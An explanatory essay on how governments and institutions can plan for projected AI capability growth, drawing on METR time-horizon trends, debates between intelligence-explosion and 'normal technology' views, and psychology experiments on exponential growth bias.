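# How institutions can plan for where AI is heading rather than where it stands now

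## Why the present is a poor guide when change is fast

Governments, regulators and large organisations make most of their decisions well before those decisions take effect. A legislature debates a bill for months, a ministry works out the detailed rules, and the enforcing body then hires people and learns the job. For a bridge or a school building, the delay does little harm because traffic and pupil numbers change little in that time. Artificial intelligence (AI) can change a great deal over the same period, so a plan that suits current systems may be a poor fit for those in use when it takes effect. Planning for where AI is heading means predicting what AI will be like by then, and choosing measures that fit that prediction or still work if it is wrong.

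The time between deciding on a measure and the measure taking effect is its lead time. Advice has a lead time too. The UK Government Office for Science developed a set of AI scenarios in 2023 but published them only in April 2025. It replaced them with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) because, it said, AI capabilities, investment and geopolitics had shifted profoundly since 2023. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl similarly explained that they issued an early update to the International AI Safety Report, an expert review for policymakers first published in January 2025, because one report a year could not keep up with the field.

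### Level, rate of change and doubling time

The current level of a quantity does not show how fast it is changing. Suppose that AI systems can handle an hour's worth of human work in each of two fields, and that this figure doubles every seven months in one field and every five years in the other. A survey today would find the two fields equal. Two years later, AI would handle almost eleven hours of work in the fast field and about 80 minutes in the slow one. A planner with a long lead time therefore needs to know how AI's abilities are changing over time as well as their present level.

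When something grows by a constant percentage each month, it always takes the same time to double, whatever value it starts from. Call this doubling time D and the lead time L. Then L/D doublings fit into the lead time, and since each one multiplies the quantity by two, the quantity grows over the lead time by a factor of

2^(L/D)

The most frequently cited AI trend is the growth in models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The evaluation organisation METR measures it mainly on software tasks. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, or about 6.4 months. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

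Take a measure with a lead time of 12 months. At a seven-month doubling time, 12/7 gives about 1.7 doublings, and the time horizon on the starting date will be about 3.3 times today's. At 3.6 months there are 3.3 doublings, and the multiple is about 10. The same arithmetic for other lead times gives:

| Lead time | Growth if the quantity doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
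|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 100 times |
| 36 months | 35 times | 1,000 times |

The two columns differ by a factor of three after one year and by a factor of almost 30 after three, so an error in the doubling time compounds. Today's level is the less certain of the two measurements, but an error in it does not compound. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long each task takes a human. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the recent pace, an error of that size shifts the date at which AI reaches any given task length by a little over four months, however far ahead one looks. ErnestScribbler could not test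 whether METR's harder tasks went to stronger human participants. If they did, the doubling time itself could be wrong.

The doubling time can also change. In METR's January data, it was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Over a 12-month lead time, those rates imply growth by factors of about 3.6, 7 and 17. Planners therefore have to choose which period to extrapolate from.

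### From four minutes to twelve hours

The Government Office for Science, citing METR, noted that the length of software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time had grown from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

A regulator who started work on a rule about AI-written software at the first of those dates and brought it into force at the second would have taken twenty-three months, which is not long for a law. The draft might reasonably have assumed that AI could write only fragments of code that a programmer would request and check one at a time. By the time the rule took effect, models were succeeding about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person a day and a half.

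The increase is 180-fold, or seven and a half doublings, which works out at one doubling every three months. If the regulator had extrapolated from 4 minutes using the long-run trend of one doubling every seven months, it would have predicted 39 minutes by February 2026. That is closer to the measured value than 4 minutes is, but still too low by a factor of 18. Nobody could have looked up the seven-month figure when the drafting began, because METR published it only in March 2025.

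Both endpoints are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the upper one a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because METR's collection of tasks contained few that were long enough to challenge the newest models. The lower endpoint depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its collection in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Still, an increase from 8.5 minutes to 5.3 hours would be about 37-fold, so the uncertainty affects the size of the increase without putting it in doubt.

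The increase is harder to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nearly three of the seven and a half doublings in the government's comparison fall within that easier range. The Government Office for Science also warned that the measure is specific to certain tasks, allows for failure half the time and does not imply equal autonomy in real-world work.

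In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure was also growing more slowly than the extrapolations. A regulator concerned with ordinary office work should expect a lower level than METR's, and perhaps slower growth. The growth formula can be applied to any quantity, so much of the regulator's work is choosing one that is relevant to the rule.

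### What planning on the present assumes

An institution that designs a plan around today's AI but starts it in two years is forecasting, perhaps without meaning to, that AI will stay the same until then. Forecasters call this the no-change forecast and use it as a benchmark. A method that can't do better isn't worth the effort.

For many quantities, the present is a good forecast. If something doubles every 20 years, assuming no change over a 12-month lead time produces an error of about 3.5%, which most planners would accept. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the same assumption gives a tenth of the true value. The error depends on the ratio of lead time to doubling time, so planners can reduce it by acting faster as well as by forecasting better.

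The no-change forecast can also turn out right for AI. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four broad possibilities for 2030: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It finds too little evidence to rule any of them out and does not assign probabilities. "Progress stalls" is close to a no-change forecast, with capabilities in 2030 much like those of late 2025. Society would still change, because people would go on finding uses for the systems they already had. The paper drew on information up to October 2025, and time horizons on software tasks have kept doubling since, so if progress stalled now, capabilities would level off above those in the paper's scenario.

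There are good reasons to expect growth to flatten at some point. Much of the past decade's progress came from training larger models on more data with more computing power, and researchers found that performance improved predictably as these inputs grew. Hobbs and colleagues stressed that such "scaling laws" are regularities in past data and do not guarantee useful gains from further scaling. An S-shaped curve is close to exponential in its early part, so growth that will later level off can look the same as growth that will continue. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that when only this early part is available, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the eventual ceiling. METR had seen no sign of a slowdown in its own series, but a planner can infer little from that about where a ceiling might be.

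Institutions can plan from a trend without assuming that progress will stay fast. Planning for a tenfold increase that doesn't happen is as large an error as failing to plan for one that does. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. By then, reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful results), a recent source of gains, would take up a sizable share of computing budgets and could not keep expanding so quickly. The doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not yet arrived.

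### Anchoring

One possible reason people stay so close to the no-change forecast, even though it is often poor, is what Tversky and Kahneman (1974) called anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, they observed that people often estimate a number by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, typically by too little, so their estimates are biased towards the starting value.

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration of anchoring, participants watched a wheel of fortune land on a number between 0 and 100. They judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in groups that got 10 and 45 in groups that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not weaken the effect.

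Another of their experiments is closer to forecasting. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Five seconds is enough for only the first few multiplications, so the students had to guess the rest. The descending group had reached larger numbers by then, and its median estimate was 2,250, compared with 512 for the ascending group. The correct answer is 40,320, so the descending group was too low by a factor of 18 and the ascending group by almost 80. The ascending group was in roughly the position of someone who has seen the early part of a fast-growing series and must say where it ends up.

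*The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* reports later experiments on why adjustment falls short even when people choose the starting value themselves. Its explanation is that people adjust only until they reach an answer that seems plausible. For someone asked what AI will do in two years, the obvious starting value is what it does today, and an answer modestly above that will seem plausible. This is an inference from general experiments, though. The wheel-of-fortune experiment concerned a fixed fact and the experiment with products concerned arithmetic, so neither measured how people judge a technology that is still changing. Tversky and Kahneman also regarded such shortcuts as usually effective, and starting from today's value does no harm when that value is hardly changing.

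### Three ways of planning ahead

Trend extrapolation means continuing a measured past rate of change up to the date that matters. It gives a definite number, which an institution can budget for and later check. Its weakness is that the result depends on which rate is chosen, as in Cotra's forecast for 2026. In January 2026 the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that the recent pace was faster and raised the median forecast to 24 hours. Within weeks METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, and by early March Cotra thought a year-end figure above 100 hours was more likely. The January adjustment looks like anchoring on a trend instead of on the current level, although Cotra did not describe it that way.

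Planners use scenarios when they doubt that any single forecast deserves so much trust. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future. Planners write several that differ sharply, then check how a policy would fare in each. The method is intended for deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the possible outcomes. The Government Office for Science, for example, uses five scenarios that cover slowed, continued and rapidly accelerating progress, and it does not estimate how likely each one is. A policy that holds up in all five is attractive, but if none does, planners still have to decide which futures to give the most weight.

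The remaining approach is to act on what AI has demonstrably done and adjust as new evidence comes in. Planners can agree on the adjustments beforehand by setting triggers, which are observations that set off a planned action. This approach requires the least foresight, but gathering the evidence and responding to it both take time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, does not evaluate every model, and regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on the set of tasks it was using in May 2026. Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to put in place and must be working before AI reaches a given level. If AI's level doubles every 3.6 months, the trigger has to be set at a tenth of the given level. If it doubles every seven months, the trigger can be set at about 30%. Even an institution that prefers to wait for evidence therefore needs an estimate of the growth rate to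 know how early to start.

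## The arguments for and against acting on projected change

An institution that knows how fast AI is improving can work out how early it would have to start preparing, but it still has to decide whether starting early is worthwhile and whether AI capabilities are the right thing to plan around. Researchers who agree that AI is improving quickly disagree about both. Some expect AI to bring decades of technological change within a few years and want governments to prepare for that now. Others expect people and organisations to adopt AI slowly, as they did electricity, and want governments to strengthen institutions however fast capabilities improve.

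### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will probably produce a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They reach this estimate by multiplying growth rates.

Developers have increased the computing power behind their largest training runs about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Meanwhile, better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. The combined effect is the same as increasing computing power more than tenfold a year.

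Models have also become cheaper to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. The number of AI "researchers" that companies could run would then grow 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%. Human research effort grows about 4% a year, so they describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster. They consider this a low estimate because it ignores gains from making each copy smarter.

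More research does not bring proportionally more progress. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and the easy discoveries tend to come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a formula from growth economics that allows for both effects:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, so doubling research effort speeds up progress by only about 68%. They set β at 2.4, so progress slows as technology advances unless research effort keeps growing. When research effort grows 4% a year, technology improves at a steady 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% / 2.4).

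Making a century of progress in a decade means progressing ten times as fast for ten years. Research effort must first rise 21.5-fold (10 to the power 1/0.75) to reach that pace. It must then grow 40% a year, or about 29-fold over the decade, to maintain that pace as discoveries get harder. Together, these increases multiply research effort by about 620, which is equivalent to almost doubling it every year.

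MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario easily meets this threshold. In it, training runs have stopped growing, AI does not speed up its own improvement, and the remaining gains slow by about 30%. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade, and the formula gives more than 300 years of progress. To allow for experiments and equipment that AI cannot speed up, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of the increase in the conservative scenario.

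### The premise that carries most weight

The growth rate could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion, but the premise that AI will match human researchers has no such margin. The decade of rapid progress begins only when AI can do almost all the mental work in research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely within two decades and possible well within one. As evidence, they cite the seven-month doubling time for task length and a test of PhD-level science questions, on which leading models went from barely better than guessing to outperforming experts in 18 months. They acknowledge that such tests consist of self-contained tasks with quick feedback, while working researchers have to choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for results.

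Partial automation would bring a much smaller speed-up. Suppose AI takes over four fifths of research work and only people can do the rest. Even if every human researcher moves to that last fifth, progress becomes at most five times faster, however many AI systems are running.

MacAskill and Moorhouse answer a related worry, about slow physical experiments, by pointing out that overall progress is an average across fields. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance enough to make up for a lack of progress in medicine. That answer still requires AI to do nearly everything in the fields that advance fastest. Even if AI is already speeding up AI research, it might not speed up other fields, and Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence.

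The result also depends on the choice of formula. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try one in which extra researchers run out of useful things to do much sooner, because some experiments must be done in sequence. A ten-million-fold increase in research effort then raises the growth rate of technology from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. That is above the 15% they need, but they concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially if discoveries also get harder. Growth reaches 19.6% only once the whole increase has happened. If effort climbs steadily through the decade, growth averages about 10.6% a year, which would mean roughly 70 years of progress in ten. Few institutions could cope with that either, so the case for preparing still holds at this slower rate, though it would not hold if AI stayed well short of human researchers.

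### Decisions that cannot wait

One argument against acting early is that governments might leave the problems AI causes for more capable AI to solve. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand, for example, has limited value if AI will soon do it far better. They reject the argument where people and procedures cause the delay. If events had moved ten times faster, leaders would have had 31 hours to resolve the Cuban missile crisis. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice, which better advice would not shorten. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years.

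Some dangers may also arrive before the AI that could help with them. Someone might use moderately capable AI to take over a country and would then control the more capable AI that followed. Early rules can also last a long time. The last significant international agreement on outer space stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, and governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons.

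Their most unusual argument is that the United States and China have a reason to agree now to share the power and resources that come from advanced AI, because neither knows which of them will lead. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% to a 20% chance of everything. Once one country has won, it has no reason to sign. Waiting usually helps because it brings more information, but here more information makes agreement harder. The agreement would have to bind the winner afterwards, though, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very difficult.

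Some advocates of early preparation compare it to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire starts. They argue that much of it has few downsides even if AI does not advance as projected. This is easy to accept for training civil servants to use AI, but harder for slowing AI development, which they also discuss, because a slowdown would delay AI's benefits too.

### AI as normal technology

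In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and getting people and businesses to adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, and society feels the effects only after adoption.

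Self-driving cars show one of these limits, because developers need road trials to find failures they did not foresee. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, describes Waymo's driverless cars honking at one another at night after crowding into a parking lot. Cotra told Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that developers have to wait for such data, and that people may not want to be guinea pigs in the meantime. Organisations and laws can take even longer to change. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are plain.

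They therefore expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving rapidly, so a new benchmark record is not evidence against their view. They also doubt that anyone can forecast the effects. The guide notes that a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo was strikingly accurate about AI technology up to 2026 but mostly wrong about its social consequences. A planner who predicts capabilities correctly may still prepare for the wrong problems.

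Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, the ability to withstand and adapt to harms that nobody predicted. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer whoever attacks it and whatever tools they use. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous models out of most hands. They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. Their 2025 essay warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

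Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, when they founded the research organisation STABL. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call for dramatic institutional change. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. In medicine, the first group predicts that AI will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but want to know how to make drug testing faster.

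They have also moved closer to MacAskill and Moorhouse on AI that improves itself. The 2025 guide said that the field was nowhere near it and gave the subject little space. In 2026, measuring progress towards it became the first item on their research agenda, partly to get early warning. In a first test of whether AI can match human researchers, they asked AI agents to carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between such work and verifiable tasks, whose results a computer or person can check quickly. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, and a different result would weaken their case.

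Slow adoption is a better guide for some institutions than for others. A ministry planning for AI in hospitals can reasonably start from how quickly hospitals change. An agency defending against cyberattacks has to consider the fastest adopter, because one capable group can do serious damage while most businesses are still running trials. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is partly why they favour resilience. But resilience also takes time to build. Narayanan and Kapoor partly blame sclerosis in the US federal government for its neglect of resilience, and an institution that changes slowly has to start early even if AI's effects arrive slowly.

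### How much a trend proves

In *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, attributes repeated underestimates of AI progress to "exponential blindness". Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage "exponential growth bias". Hammond's example is a paper by University of Pennsylvania researchers, who argued that METR's time-horizon trend was an S-curve about to flatten. The same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models that kept to the trend, and Hammond considered the paper effectively debunked.

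The releases were good evidence against an immediate plateau, and time horizons kept doubling through 2026. This evidence does not rule out a later plateau, since the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. Separately, Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark is not designed well enough for people to rely on it as heavily as they do, an objection that adding more models to the graph does not address.

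Narayanan and Kapoor give single releases little weight in either direction. Interest in their essay rose after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, which they called strange in their guide because they had never predicted that capabilities would stall. They would rather improve measurement of current AI, for instance by detecting when AI agents become capable enough to have large effects in a particular field. Evidence of real effects is more relevant to policy than a benchmark score, but it comes later, perhaps too late for a policy that takes two years to set up.

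### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments can change the course of a new technology fairly cheaply but do not yet know what effects it will have. By the time they know, businesses and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this problem. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct cheaply if they proved mistaken.

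MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about losing control, for example if one country pulls ahead and no longer needs to bargain. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about not knowing what is coming. They note in their guide that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many people had predicted had not materialised by 2025.

The faster businesses adopt AI, the harder the dilemma is. Suppose the effects of a new AI product become clear after one year. If businesses take ten years to build their work around it, a government has nine years in which it understands those effects and can still change the product fairly easily. If businesses take 18 months, the government has six months. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is slow, governments have time in many areas to learn before they act.

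### When preparing pays

An institution can think fast AI progress unlikely and still be right to prepare for it. Suppose preparing costs 1, and an unprepared institution would lose 20 if fast progress came, while a prepared one would lose nothing more. If the chance of fast progress is p, the expected loss is 20p without preparation and 1 with it, so preparing is the better choice when p is above 5%.

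The institution may do better still by waiting to prepare until there is a clear sign of fast progress. If the time between the sign and the loss (the warning time) is longer than the lead time, the institution spends 1 only when it needs to, and its expected cost is p. If the warning time is shorter, the measure is ready too late and the expected loss is 20p, the same as for never preparing.

| Expected cost | 2% chance of fast progress | 10% chance | 50% chance |
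|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Never prepare | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| Wait, with enough warning | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Wait, with too little warning | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |

Waiting is the best choice in every column if the warning comes in time, and it has no advantage over doing nothing if it doesn't. The institution usually cannot be sure whether the warning will come in time. At a 10% chance of fast progress, waiting beats preparing now only if the warning is more than about 53% likely to come in time. At a 50% chance of fast progress, that threshold rises to about 95%.

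Warning time also shrinks as progress speeds up. A sign that gives 12 months' warning when the doubling time is seven months gives only about six months' warning when it is 3.6 months, which is too little for a measure that takes 12 months to put in place.

Institutions can get round this by doing the slow part of the work early. Suppose drafting a law and agreeing on who will enforce it costs 0.2 and cuts the remaining lead time from 12 months to six. Hiring staff and buying equipment costs the other 0.8 and can wait for the sign. If six months' warning is enough, the expected cost at a 10% chance of fast progress is 0.28, compared with 1 for preparing fully now.

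### False alarms and measures that are hard to undo

The 5% threshold holds only if the measure works. Narayanan and Kapoor object to relying on prediction because a measure designed before anyone knows AI's effects may fail to address them. If the measure has a one-in-four chance of fitting the problem that arrives, its expected benefit falls to a quarter of what it was and the threshold rises to 20%.

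The threshold also assumes that a false alarm wastes only the preparation. Officials who have prepared for something that did not happen may ignore the next warning. Suppose a false alarm makes them 40 percentage points less likely to act on a later, genuine warning, and such a warning has a one-in-ten chance of coming. With 20 at stake, the expected additional loss is 0.8, nearly as much as the wasted preparation.

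Restrictions that outlive their purpose can do far more harm. Suppose a restriction does 1 unit of harm for each year it stays in force after the expected progress fails to arrive. The threshold rises from 5% to about 10% if the government repeals the restriction after one year, and to about 37% if repeal takes ten years. An expiry date can therefore make sense of a restriction that would otherwise be a mistake.

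Resilience does well in this calculation because it is useful even when AI progress is slow. If a hospital's backup systems pay for themselves in ordinary power cuts and computer failures, the hospital should install them whatever the chance of fast progress. But they may leave much of the danger. If they prevent only half of the loss of 20, a 10% chance of fast progress leaves an expected loss of 1, and the hospital has to decide whether a more specialised measure is worth adding.

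Doing nothing can also be hard to undo. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, two countries can strike a deal only while neither is ahead, so they may lose the chance if they wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreements on the use of resources in space that take effect only under a stated condition, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Countries would get the slow negotiations done early, while they still had reason to compromise, and the restrictions would have little effect on them if the condition were never met.

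## Experiments on how people judge accelerating change

To choose between preparing now and waiting, an institution needs a fair idea of how much AI will change in the meantime. Psychologists have tested such judgements since the 1970s, mostly with questions about pollution, savings and disease. They have repeatedly found that people underestimate exponential growth, a bias (called exponential growth bias) that Hammond blames for low expectations of AI. People make much smaller errors when the same growth is described differently, so part of the problem is how analysts report trends.

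### A famous study and its flaws

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of air pollution for five successive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Some participants estimated by intuition what the index would be five years later, and others estimated when it would reach 25,000. The correct answer to the first question is 25,000, according to Teichman and Zamir's *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (2022). In some versions of the task, 90% of participants gave an answer below half the correct figure, and two thirds gave one below a tenth of it. Participants did no better with a graph, or when they estimated each of the five years in turn.

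In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls this study seriously flawed, although researchers cite it more and more. Teichman and Zamir summarise two of the objections: the study's numbers do not follow an exponential function, and air pollution need not grow exponentially, so participants could make their own assumptions about what would happen next.

The first objection makes little difference to the result. The index rises by successive yearly factors of 2.3, 2.9, 2.75 and 2.7. If it kept growing at the last rate, it would reach about 21,000 instead of 25,000, and an answer below 2,500 would still be far too low. The second objection is harder to dismiss, because someone who expected pollution to level off could sensibly have given a low answer.

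Teichman and Zamir argue that the criticism does not undermine the large body of later research. Some of that research does avoid the second problem. The interest rate determines how a savings account grows, so people have no reason to expect the growth to level off. Yet most participants in McKenzie and Liersch's *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011) expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years.

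Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to continue trends in scatterplots. Participants continued straight lines precisely and with little bias, but underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy.

### How people arrive at low answers

Wagenaar and his colleagues described the error with a simple formula. Suppose a series really grows by a factor of e^b at each step, where e is about 2.718. People continue it as if the factor were

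α × e^(βb)

with α equal to 1 or slightly more. According to Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, β was typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a series that grows 2.7-fold a year looks as if it were growing by 22% a year. The pollution index would then go from 148 to about 400 in five years, which is less than the 613 that comes from adding the last year's increase five more times. If officials judged AI in the same way, they would turn a hundredfold increase over two years into one of about 2.5-fold.

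Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, disputed the formula, arguing that a polynomial, a curve that steepens more slowly than an exponential, fitted people's answers better. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, defended the original approach but conceded that the underestimation was much clearer than the mental process behind it.

One reason may be that people estimate growth in different ways. Teichman and Zamir report that when Fabian Christandl and Detlef Fetchenhauer asked participants to describe their thoughts, about a third had simply multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods. Others had done the same and then added something for compounding, often too little, which resembles anchoring. The rest had guessed or made other mistakes.

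This may also be why calculators help so little. In one savings experiment, people who had to use a calculator or pencil and paper did no better than people who weren't allowed to use either. People can get the right answer from a calculator only if they know that the growth compounds.

### Judging the spread of COVID-19

The pandemic let researchers test the bias on rapid, ongoing growth that participants had good reason to care about. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average estimates rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Doubts about whether the growth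 would continue cannot explain this error, because the cases had already occurred.

Lammers and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by having some participants work out 15 days of growth in five three-day steps instead of all at once. These participants underestimated the growth less and were more willing to support social distancing and a lockdown. How people calculate growth can therefore affect which policies they accept, at least in a survey.

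### The same growth as a percentage and as a doubling time

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, report an experiment they ran in late March 2020 with 227 students, nearly all at Swiss universities. They recruited most often from law, medicine and architecture, and excluded students of mathematics, science and engineering. Participants imagined a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease and estimated, without a calculator, how many it would have after 30 days.

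One group learned how fast the disease was spreading as a daily percentage and the other as a doubling time. In a slow outbreak, cases grew by 9% a day, or doubled every eight days. In a fast one, they grew by 26% a day, or doubled every three days. Participants also estimated how many cases the country would avoid by slowing the outbreak from the fast rate to the slow one.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, percentage group | Median answer, doubling-time group | Share too low, percentage group | Share too low, doubling-time group |
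|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the slow outbreak | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 65% | 41% |
| Cases in the fast outbreak | 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 | 90% | 67% |
| Cases avoided by slowing it | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 | 94% | 87% |

In the fast outbreak, the median answer was too low by a factor of 67 in the percentage group and by a factor of about four in the doubling-time group. A doubling time probably helps because people can count the doublings. There are ten in 30 days, and someone who counted only eight would get from 1,000 cases to 256,000, a quarter of the total after ten. In the slow outbreak, the doubling-time group's median was slightly too high, so the format does not simply make underestimates smaller.

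At the recent pace, AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so it would double ten times over a three-year lead time, as cases do in the fast outbreak. An analyst could also correctly describe this as growth of 21% a month, but readers given that figure may estimate far less growth than readers given the doubling time. Where a source gives only a percentage, Schonger and Sele recommend dividing 72 by it to get an approximate doubling time, which for 21% a month is 3.4 months.

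The question about slowing the outbreak produced the worst answers. The median answer was too low by a factor of 115 in the percentage group and 12 in the doubling-time group. The difference between the groups' shares of low answers could be due to chance. Many students gave a figure smaller than the difference between their own estimates for the two outbreaks. Planners face a similar question when they compare two possible growth rates, and they may underestimate the gap between the two trends even if they understand each one separately.

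Asking about time also helps. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele's first analysis of the experiment, describes further groups who estimated how much time a slowdown would gain instead of how many cases it would avoid. These groups made smaller errors. The calculation is easier, because ten doublings take 30 days in the fast outbreak and 80 in the slow one, so the slowdown gains 50 days. The equivalent question for AI is when models will be able to complete a week-long task, rather than how long a task they will manage in two years, and a regulator with a fixed lead time needs that date anyway.

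The students answered intuitively, whereas officials have more time and can use a spreadsheet. The students also received a flat fee, but Teichman and Zamir cite an experiment in which raising the maximum reward for accuracy from $15 to $75 had no effect, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain the errors.

### Warnings, charts and practice

Most of the Swiss students already knew about the bias. When Schonger and Sele asked how other participants would answer the question about the fast outbreak, 83% of the percentage group and 91% of the doubling-time group expected them to answer too low. Most also answered too low themselves. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a systematic review, notes that many non-experts overestimate how well they can judge exponential growth. Warning a committee about the bias is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent it.

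A logarithmic chart helps more because each step up its vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, which people are good at continuing. Ciccione and colleagues found that a logarithmic scale reduced the bias, as did knowing more mathematics. In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found that people with more mathematical education had no advantage at first but improved more after an intervention. Readers who rarely use logarithmic charts may therefore need an explanation. These charts can also hide how much an increase matters, because going from one hour to ten looks the same as going from ten to a hundred.

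More data can make accelerating growth harder to see. Wagenaar and Timmers found that people extrapolated better from 3, 20 and 148 than from a series with four more values in between. The larger jumps made the change more obvious. A briefing that gives AI's time horizon once a year might therefore leave a more accurate impression than one that gives it for every model.

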